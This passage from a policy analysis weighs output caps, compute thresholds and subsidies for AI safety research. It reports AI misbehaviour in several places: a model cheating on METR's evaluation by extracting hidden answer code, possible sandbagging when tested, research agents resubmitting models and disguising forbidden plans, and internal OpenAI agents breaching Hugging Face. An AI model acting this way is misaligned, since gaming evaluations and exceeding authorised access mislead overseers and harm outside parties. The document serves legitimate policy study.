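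The difference comes from how deployers respond when the builder does less. Tsoy's deployers have a target for total safety and make up any shortfall, because each unit of data costs the same and becomes less useful as the total grows. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, each point of safety is worth the same but costs more than the one before. The deployer therefore adds 25 points wherever the builder stops, and makes up a shortfall only if a legal standard requires it to.

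The timing of payment also matters. In Tsoy's model, the builder negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so doing less reduces the fee. In the other model, the companies fix the builder's share of the revenue in advance, and the builder keeps that share even if it does nothing.

Which model fits better probably depends on the kind of safety work. A travel agency can collect more examples of questions about cancelled bookings if the builder has too few, but it would struggle to remove dangerous knowledge of biology from an AI model that runs on the builder's computers. For protections that deployers can't easily add, a weak standard for deployers alone is riskier, and the builder should have to meet a standard as well.

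### Where to aim a subsidy or a limit

A subsidy corrects the vertical spillover if it goes to the builder. The builder in the travel example can charge for half of what its work saves the agencies, so refunding half of its costs leads it to do the 15 units that are best for the companies together. The subsidy makes safety cheaper, but the agencies' target remains too low if they don't pay for harm to outsiders.

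Suppose the agencies bear a quarter of the avoidable harm at first and a new law makes them pay for all of it. They then aim for a safety level of 20, close to the best level, and the 50% refund for the builder costs the state only 7.5. With subsidies alone, the state has to pay about 71% of the agencies' data costs and 86% of the builder's, about 96 in total, to reach a level of about 19. The builder needs a larger refund here because the agencies' subsidy makes the builder's work less valuable to them.

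A limit on deployers' output does not correct the spillover. If each agency has to cut its sales by a fifth, its safety target falls from 10 to about 8, because it has fewer sales to protect, as with the cap in the two-developer model, and an agency already at its limit can't use lower accident costs to win customers from rivals. The builder still adds only 3 units, because it can charge for only half of the data costs it saves the agencies. If the agencies left all safety work to the builder, the limit would reduce the builder's work too.

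An output limit can encourage investment in quality when it applies only to a market leader. *Regulating quality by regulating quantity* models an established firm facing a new competitor, and finds that limiting the established firm's output is better for the industry than setting a minimum quality standard. The limit protects the newcomer from price competition, which makes improving its product more profitable. A regulator could similarly limit a dominant deployer's output to help a small one compete, but the company that built the model would still receive only part of the value of its safety work.

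## Can a regulator measure the output it wants to limit?

A cap in the two-developer model limits q, the number of units of AI that a developer deploys. The regulator can see q, the developer controls it, and harm rises with it. Petrol sales come close to meeting all three conditions. A government can count the litres a company sells, the company decides how many to sell, and each litre releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide when burned. AI has no natural unit like this, so a regulator would have to choose a stand-in for q.

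| Measure | Who can observe it | How a developer could get around it | How closely harm follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and its cloud provider | Build on an existing model, or use more compute after training | Loosely, and less each year |
| Total compute | The developer and data centre operators, and chip sellers roughly | Find more efficient methods, or move abroad | Loosely, because safety research uses the same chips |
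| Text produced | The developer, through its billing records | Use a larger model that does more with each word | Fairly well for everyday harm, badly for catastrophes |
| Users or revenue | Auditors and tax authorities | Give the product away, or keep the system in-house | Fairly well for everyday harm, badly for catastrophes |
| Capability in tests | Anyone the developer allows to test the system | Score low on the test | Most closely, if the test works |

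### Training compute

Legislators have mostly chosen to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have extra duties. The European Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the same category if its capabilities or impact are comparable. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a legal briefing.

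None of these laws limits output. The state laws require developers above the threshold to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. But the laws still show how well governments can measure AI, because someone has to determine whether a model is above the threshold.

Outsiders find it hard to measure training compute. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) noted that developers of most well-known commercial models don't disclose it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the state's compute threshold is far above what any current model used, while Mondaq counted a handful of models over the threshold in July 2026. Mondaq's count looks more plausible, because *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the largest training runs at close to 10²⁷ operations.

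A regulator with legal powers can ask developers for information. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers that give misleading answers risk a fine. Developers have firm control over how much compute a training run uses, and they usually know the figure before they start. Training compute is therefore reasonably visible to a regulator.

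Training compute is only loosely linked to harm, because it is just one of the things that determine what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to regulate AI after training, summarises four ways to get a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold. A developer can train a smaller existing model a little further (fine-tuning), reuse parts of other models, enlarge a model it already has, or let the finished model use more compute on each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, and notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

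California's law closes part of this gap. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, the law counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a model that crosses the threshold stays covered. But it doesn't count compute used for inference, the running of a finished model. *Beyond Training* found that every existing threshold applies to training compute and that none creates a duty based on inference. It suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴ if the system can reason at length or try many answers. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured a case so extreme.

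A better model can need less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more.

There are reasons both to raise and to lower the EU threshold. Developers keep spending more on training, so more models exceed a fixed threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass 10²⁵ within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But developers are also learning to do more with the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore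 burden companies whose models are no longer exceptional and miss dangerous models trained with less compute.

Changing the threshold takes time. The European Commission can do it without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, but the Commission had not committed to a change by April. In California, an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed this power, according to a California Assembly analysis, and the state's Department of Technology now sends them a recommendation once a year. The federal government has kept more flexibility. A recent executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for the most advanced models and lets the director of the National Security Agency set the compute threshold.

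### The same compute does more each year

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives estimates of this reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold each year. That range is too wide for a regulator to plan around, but even the lowest estimate is a problem for a fixed threshold. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, and most of the duties start in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when the governor signed the law will take about 2 × 10²⁵ when most of the duties start.

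The two-developer model can show what this would do to a cap. Suppose the regulator can count compute but cannot see how much AI the compute delivers:

true output = measured output × efficiency

In this example, efficiency starts at 1 and triples within a year. Tripling is the lowest figure in the published range for training, and the example applies it to deployment. The regulator caps measured output at 65 units, the best cap from earlier, and does not adjust it afterward. The table compares this cap with a tax of about 26 dollars per measured unit, which has the same effect on the first day.

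| Months since the start | Efficiency | True output the cap permits | Deployment under the cap | Welfare under the cap | Deployment under the tax | Welfare under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 65 | 65 | 1,949 | 65 | 1,949 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 86 | 86 | 1,753 | 71 | 1,931 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 113 | 91 | 1,637 | 76 | 1,893 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 195 | 91 | 1,637 | 82 | 1,810 |

After a year, the cap permits 195 units, more than twice what developers would deploy without a limit. It stops having any effect in less than four months, and would do so in about one month if efficiency grew 60-fold in a year.

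The tax loses its effect more slowly. When efficiency triples, a tax of 26 dollars per measured unit becomes about 9 dollars per true unit, which still discourages some deployment. A regulator that expects to update its rules rarely therefore has another reason to prefer a tax.

The regulator could hold true output at 65 units by tightening the cap by about 9% every month, but only if it knew how fast efficiency was growing. If it prepared for a 60-fold increase in efficiency and the increase was only threefold, its cap would permit about 3 units of true output by the end of the year. Welfare would then be about 190 dollars per developer, compared with 1,637 dollars if the regulator had done nothing.

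A research subsidy reduces the welfare lost when a cap fails. With a cap of 80 units and a subsidy of 100 dollars per point, the cap stops working after about two months. Welfare then falls only from 2,400 to 2,294 dollars, because the subsidy still makes each unit much safer.

The example leaves out two effects that would make the problem worse. More efficient AI is also cheaper to produce, so developers would want to deploy more than 91 units once the cap no longer constrained them. A cap on compute also gives developers a strong reason to become more efficient, because they have no other way to grow. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American restrictions on chip exports had this effect on DeepSeek, which matched leading models at a fraction of their training and running costs. If they are right, developers will undermine a compute limit sooner if it constrains them sooner.

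### Compute used after training, and inside the company

A limit on total compute would cover training and everything after it. This matters because running models now takes at least as much compute as building them. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily prompts take about 10²⁷ operations a year, roughly as many as it takes to train a leading model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of inference to training compute of about four to one, and expects it to rise.

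The same paper proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. If the weights are equal, a model with a tenth of the training compute and ten times the inference compute gets the same score. This would remove much of the benefit of shifting compute from training to inference, but somebody would have to choose the weights and revise them as methods change.

A measure of total compute also includes a developer's use of its own systems. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the main driver was a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. A cap on sales would not have covered the attack, because no customer was using the agents.

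In the model, only deployed units cause harm. Suppose instead that units run internally are just as dangerous, and that each developer obeys a cap of 65 units but runs another 26 internally, still bearing a quarter of all the harm. Total harm is then 3,293 dollars per developer, the same as without a cap, and customers get 26 fewer units. Internal units could well be more dangerous than the ones on sale, if developers test models before their safeguards are finished.

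Lawmakers have partly anticipated this. Under California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

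Internal use is easier to define in law than to measure. When a company sells access to a model, an auditor can check the record of customers and invoices, but internal use is recorded only in the developer's own logs. A regulator can compare these logs with the number of chips in the developer's data centres, but that number shows only how much computing the chips could have done, not whether they were running a safety experiment or an attack.

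### Permits for computation

Bornstein and Bedi propose a market in permits to run AI, modelled on the markets that governments use to limit carbon emissions. They aim to save energy and give smaller companies a new source of income, not to improve safety, but their scheme is a useful test of how an output limit for AI might work in practice.

Each year, a government body would give every large AI company a number of free allowances, measured in units of power. Companies could trade them or save them for later, and would pay a heavy penalty for exceeding them. Two formulas determine how much computation a company can do:

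allowances = company's compute use × benchmark power per operation × adjustment factor

operations permitted = allowances ÷ company's own power per operation

Suppose two companies each use 100 units of compute, the benchmark is 0.9 units of power per unit of compute, and the adjustment factor is 1. Each company gets 90 allowances. A company that needs only 0.75 units of power per unit of compute uses 75 allowances and can sell 15. A company that needs 1.2 units of power per unit of compute would use 120 allowances, 30 more than it has. If it buys the 15 its competitor can sell, it must still cut its computation by about an eighth.

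Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model use less compute with permit trading than without it. Each company weighs better performance against the cost of computation, and trading adds to that cost because a company can't sell a permit it uses. For example, in one version of their formula, compute falls from 10 units to about 7 if an operation costs 0.01 to run and a permit for it sells for 0.01.

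However, the proof takes the price of a permit as given, so the number of allowances affects how many permits a company buys or sells but not how much compute it uses. In a real market, a government that handed out too many allowances would push the price towards zero, and the reduction would disappear. The government would also base each company's allowances on how much compute it already uses, so a company could expect more free permits later if it used more compute now, and the total could keep growing. Bornstein and Bedi rely on the benchmark to tighten as companies become more efficient.

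As a safety policy, the scheme has larger gaps. It covers only inference for consumers, to avoid holding back research, so it would miss both training and internal evaluations like the ones that led to the Hugging Face attack. The formula for permitted operations has the same form as the ceiling on total harm discussed earlier, but it lets a company run more operations if it saves electricity, whether or not its systems are safe. If power per operation fell by two thirds before the regulator updated the benchmark, the same allowances would permit three times as much computation.

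A regulator could adapt the scheme by using the adjustment factor to give more allowances to companies with safer systems. Bornstein and Bedi already allow for different factors, for example to penalise companies that broke the rules the year before. But the regulator would then need a measure of harm per unit, and if it had a good one, it could limit harm directly.

### Tokens, users and revenue

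Some measures of output, such as tokens, are closer to what customers receive. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. Developers often charge business customers by the token, so a regulator could audit billing records. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have proposed a tax on tokens sold to users, mainly to raise revenue, and Bornstein and Bedi describe the tax as a promising way to discourage wasteful use.

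Tokens are an inconsistent measure of AI output, though, because larger models use more compute for each one. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a prompt and answer of 750 tokens take about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations on a model with half a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By the same arithmetic, a model ten times as large would need ten times the compute. A cap on tokens would push developers towards larger models that do more with each token. It would also miss models that people download and run on their own computers, because nobody counts those tokens.

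Revenue is easier to verify because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. California applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the National Law Review explains, and Illinois uses the same figure. Both states include the revenue of affiliates, so a company can't avoid the duties by splitting itself up. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies meet California's definition.

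California's legislators originally set the revenue threshold at 100 million dollars and raised it to answer the bill's opponents. Revenue shows which companies can afford to comply with a law, but it is a poor measure of which ones are dangerous. A well-funded start-up could train a model as powerful as any on the market before selling anything. In California, it would still have some duties because of its training compute, but not the strictest ones.

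The number of users is a better guide to everyday harms, such as fraud or bad advice, which grow roughly in step with use. The EU's Joint Research Centre, which advises the European Commission, has studied a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But a single user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a system that acts on its own may cause one without any users.

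### Testing what a system can do

Catastrophic harm probably depends more on what a system can do than on how many people use it. A regulator could therefore limit capability directly instead of using proxies, for example by prohibiting the release of systems that exceed a certain score. This requires a score that accurately reflects capability, and a test from June 2026 shows how hard it has become to produce one.

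METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A time horizon of one hour means that a model succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

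| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

If a law prohibited models with a time horizon above 24 hours, METR's standard method would put GPT-5.6 Sol safely below the limit, and either of the other two methods would put it far above. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That judgement is sensible, but a developer could easily challenge it in court.

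Cheating raised the score in METR's tests, but a legal limit on capability would also give developers a reason to want a low score. They could get one by choosing unhelpful instructions or putting little effort into the test. A model might also hold back on its own if it detected that it was being tested, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

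Access is another difficulty. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on this kind of evaluation as formal oversight. A legal right of access would strengthen a regulator's position but would not solve the scoring problem.

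Developers don't fully control how capable a model will be. A developer can choose to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, but it learns what the model can do only after training, and sometimes only after users have had it for months. A capability limit therefore works better as a condition for release than as a quantity developers can plan around.

### Where compute is good enough

The argument for limiting compute is that it is easy to find and count. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* lists four advantages: a regulator can quantify compute, detect it, and deny it to particular users, and only a few companies manufacture the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that would count their own operations and shut down at a limit. It suggests that a software update could bring a simpler version to existing chips within a year, with each chip needing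 outside approval for each quota of operations. A tamper-proof version would take longer, especially if manufacturers had to redesign the chips.

Critics question how well compute predicts harm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who considers the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds shortsighted. Both sides have a point, because a regulator may be able to measure compute even if it is a poor guide to risk. How much the disagreement matters depends on how the regulator wants to use the measurement.

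Compute is good enough for deciding which developers must report to the government or submit to tests. A mistake means some unnecessary paperwork or a missed model that the regulator can add later. The EU's rules use compute this way. Their threshold only creates a presumption, which Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts want developers to be able to rebut.

A compute limit can also serve for a temporary halt to the largest training runs, because efficiency gains loosen it only so much over a few months and drafters can leave a margin for them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify compute thresholds, and these prohibit training outright above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. This thousandfold spread shows how little agreement there is on where the danger starts. One proposal prohibits both training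 runs above 10²⁷ operations and computers that perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A computer running at that speed limit would take almost four months to reach the training limit, which would give inspectors some time to notice.

Rules on how developers divide their compute, such as the compute minimums that the AI Futures Project proposed, work a little better than fixed caps because the regulator needs to know only percentages. Even so, 5% of a developer's compute supports more capability research each year.

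In the two-developer model, the cap has to hold deployment at the best level for years, and compute is a poor basis for such a cap. Drift in the measure is a bigger problem than imprecision. If the best cap let through 20% more output than intended, and the error stayed at 20%, welfare would still be 1,870 dollars per developer, and the cap would keep three quarters of its benefit. If the error instead grew threefold a year, the benefit would be gone in four months. A regulator could reduce the drift by regularly testing how much the same compute can do and adjusting the cap, but it would then face the problem of measuring capability again.

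All of these uses depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of compute. *The Closing Window* warns that developers may eventually be able to train catastrophically dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters of chips, or even on a single consumer graphics chip. Long before then, small developers would be able to evade a compute limit that still binds the large developers who comply with it.

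## Can a funder tell how much safety research it is paying for?

A subsidy, like an output limit, requires the government to measure something. In the two-developer model, the government pays for each point of safety research, where a point is the amount that reduces the harm per unit of output by one dollar. No government can buy research by the point, so it has to pay for something it can check, such as the money a developer spends on safety research, the results, or the harm that the results prevent.

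Suppose a developer wants public money to make its chatbot less likely to help someone build a weapon. An auditor can use payslips and invoices to confirm that the developer spent the money, but it is harder to confirm that the money went to safety. To check the results, the funder needs experts who can rerun the experiments and test whether the chatbot now refuses dangerous requests in general or only the ones in the original test. The harm prevented is even harder to verify, because nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without the research.

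Testing can't show a funder that rare harms have been ruled out. If a chatbot gets through 3,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar conversations. Over a billion conversations, that still allows up to a million dangerous answers, and people trying to break the safeguards will have conversations unlike the ones tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the evidence safety researchers need, since they have to show what nobody can make a system do, while capability researchers show what it can do. A score of 99.9% on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is therefore less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

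A tax credit, such as the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, is based on spending, which is the easiest of these to check, although companies can misreport it too.

### Relabelling in China

Relabelling means reporting other spending as research to collect a subsidy. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured it with the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

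Under a programme called InnoCom, a Chinese firm paid 15% tax on its profits instead of the usual 25% if it spent enough on research. The threshold was 3% of sales for large firms, 4% for medium-sized firms and 6% for small ones. A large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 24 million would be 6 million short of the threshold. Reporting another 6 million of research would save it about 10 million in tax. It could do the research, or it could report 6 million yuan of office salaries and travel as research.

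Firms did both. Many reported research spending just above the threshold for their size, and they did not cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates regardless of their research spending until 2008, and they began to cluster only after they lost those rates. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, and the other administrative expenses fell abruptly at each threshold, where reported research rose. In large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

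Some of that drop may be legitimate, because a tax break can prompt a firm to count research it had overlooked. The firms that chose to qualify may also have differed from the rest. The economists therefore built a model in which firms choose between real research and relabelling, and fitted it to the data. They estimate that firms relabelled 24.2% of the research they reported, ranging from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Assuming that a quarter of the drop was legitimate left most of their estimates almost unchanged. Firms with few good research opportunities relabelled the most. The programme also increased real research by about 16% in the median firm that took part.

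If AI developers relabelled the same average share, a 25% credit would cost the state 33 dollars for every 100 dollars of real safety research. In the two-developer model, this does only modest damage. Suppose the government caps output at 80 units and pays each developer for 13.3 points of research, of which only 10.1 are real. Welfare falls from 2,400 to 2,353 dollars per developer. If developers relabel 42%, it falls to 2,257 dollars, which is still well above the 1,949 dollars that the best cap achieves alone. (These figures leave out the cost of raising public money.)

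AI developers could probably relabel more than Chinese manufacturers did, though. Safety research is harder for an inspector to tell from other AI research than factory research is from office work, because the same people do both kinds of AI research on the same chips.

### When only part of the work is measurable

A subsidy can misdirect research even if everyone reports honestly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduce the problem with proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. (In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to the state tests in order to improve her own rating.)

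In the main version of their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends on the total. Higher pay for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The reward for a measured task should be weaker when the other tasks are harder to measure. The best contract can be a fixed wage even when part of the work can be measured well.

A safety team at an AI developer has a similar choice. Suppose it spends 50 hours a week reducing failures on a public benchmark of harmful requests and 50 hours looking for dangers that no benchmark covers, and that the harm each activity prevents rises with the square root of the hours spent on it. A subsidy for better benchmark scores then leads the team to spend 90 hours on the benchmark and 10 on the other dangers. The benchmark work prevents 34% more harm, which looks like success to the funder, but the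 team as a whole prevents 11% less. To make up the loss, the subsidy would have to pay for 25 more hours a week, split in the same way. A subsidy may therefore do harm if it mostly redirects existing researchers, though it can still be worthwhile if it attracts many new ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task by making the alternatives less rewarding. They predict that firms will restrict employees' outside activities most where the work inside the firm is hard to measure. A regulator that can't measure safety research could likewise limit capability research, as the AI Futures Project's rules on compute would. Researchers' time and chips would then have fewer profitable uses besides safety work.

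### Safety research that also raises capability

Some research improves both safety and capability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives RLHF as an example. The same training that teaches a chatbot to avoid harmful answers also teaches it to give answers people like, which makes it a better product.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far safety benchmarks measure the same thing as capability benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them into a single capability score for each model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation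 of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
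| MT-Bench | Answers that suit human preferences | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study, including TruthfulQA, tracked capability closely. For comparison, math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. A developer could train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and claim progress on safety without having done any safety research. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They list grant applications among its causes, because funders who pay for safety give researchers a reason to describe capability work as safety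 work.

An improvement on a safety benchmark can be valuable even if scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whatever the reason. But the improvement would probably have come with the next model anyway, so a subsidy for it adds little. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a bad benchmark may be unrelated to both capability and safety.

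The correlations can also change as developers train new models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment in its original 21 models, +0.07 in 19 newer models, and −0.16 in all 40 together. Models from different organisations also differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. These results don't refute *Safetywashing*, which used different benchmarks, but they show that a correlation found in one group of models may not hold in the next.

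Screening research by its correlation with capability is sensible in principle, but a funder has to choose projects before they have produced anything to measure. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), for example, models a safety fund whose research partly leaks into capability. The fund would finance a project only if the measured correlation was below a threshold. The threshold is higher when dangerous systems are further off or when the research yields a lot of safety relative to the capability it adds, and lower when much safety work remains to be done.

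A funder could instead favour fields where leakage seems unlikely. Bucknall and colleagues assess several fields to judge where rival countries could safely cooperate. They see little risk that shared safety protocols would advance capability, since these mostly codify existing knowledge. They also see little risk in many methods for verifying claims about AI systems. For example, confirming how much compute a developer used doesn't help anyone build a better model. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, is a possible exception because it can reveal properties of a system that its developers didn't know about. Bucknall and colleagues see more risk in shared infrastructure because software that speeds up safety experiments can also speed up capability experiments, though such software may add little to existing tools.

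These are expert judgements, not measurements. The fields with the least leakage are also not necessarily the ones that prevent the most harm.

### Capability gains in the two-developer model

Suppose we add a capability effect to the two-developer model, so that each point of a developer's safety research also makes each unit of its own AI worth 50 cents more to users. If this were the only change, the planner would want more research and more deployment, at 24 points and 108 units per developer. The AI would then be so safe that adding a cap to the best subsidy would gain only about 4 dollars.

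But more capable systems can also do more damage. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for making AI follow human intentions could make it more useful to people with bad intentions, and that whether they do is an empirical question. Suppose, then, that each point of research also adds 50 cents of harm per unit in the developer's own systems:

value of the first unit = 100 + 0.5 × own research

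harm per unit = 40 − S + 0.5 × own research

As before, S is the reduction in harm due to the developer's own research and half of its rival's. For society, the extra value and the extra harm cancel out, so the planner still wants 80 units and 13.3 points of research. But the developer keeps all of the extra value and bears only a quarter of the extra harm.

| Policy | Deployment, safety effect only | Welfare, safety effect only | Deployment, with capability effect | Welfare, with capability effect |
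|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 1,637 | 94.9 | 1,933 |
| Best cap alone | 65.0 | 1,949 | 71.9 | 2,156 |
| Best subsidy alone | 95.8 | 2,305 | 101.5 | 2,215 |
| Cap of 80 units and the right subsidy | 80.0 | 2,400 | 80.0 | 2,400 |

Without any policy, welfare is higher than before, because developers now have a commercial reason to do research that also prevents harm. They do 6.6 points of this research instead of 2.5, so a subsidy has less to add, and the best subsidy falls from 115 to 75 dollars per point.

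The subsidy also increases deployment more, to 101.5 units when 80 would be best. Adding a cap to the best subsidy and readjusting the subsidy now gains 185 dollars per developer instead of 95. The subsidy's lead over the best cap shrinks from 356 dollars to 60. The case for combining a subsidy with a limit is therefore stronger when safety research raises capability, as long as the extra capability is dangerous.

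### Scoring the work of automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, shows how a funder might score results. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip.

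For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another, the ordinary average is 34%, but the geometric mean is 16%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall.

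The researchers also guarded against the problems described above. They disqualified methods that clearly reduced a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Agents had to describe each method before seeing its results, and they never saw the test questions. The researchers used another benchmark, unknown to the agents, to check whether the improvement carried over. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. When agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so a funder that pays for one score may not get a broader improvement.

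For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten failures, and produced 30 ideas in total. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while a human researcher earned $150 an hour.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. People submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores, so it includes some luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top-scoring one would appear about 5 points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both made progress and passed the capability checks.

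The scores show that agents can find methods that reduce known failures in small models, and that the improvement extends to new tests and to models up to 4.7 times as large. But they aren't evidence that agents can find a danger nobody has thought to test for, because the agents would have no score to improve. The study also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

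In a harder case, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version's score in simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same kind of score that the researchers then reported, so the result is weaker evidence of real safety.

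The researchers flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating by the agents. In two thirds of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get another chance at a high score. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods were among those the researchers reported. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also confirmed which cases counted as cheating, so the true number could be higher, and a company with a subsidy at stake might try harder to avoid detection.

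### Audits, replication, prizes and public institutes

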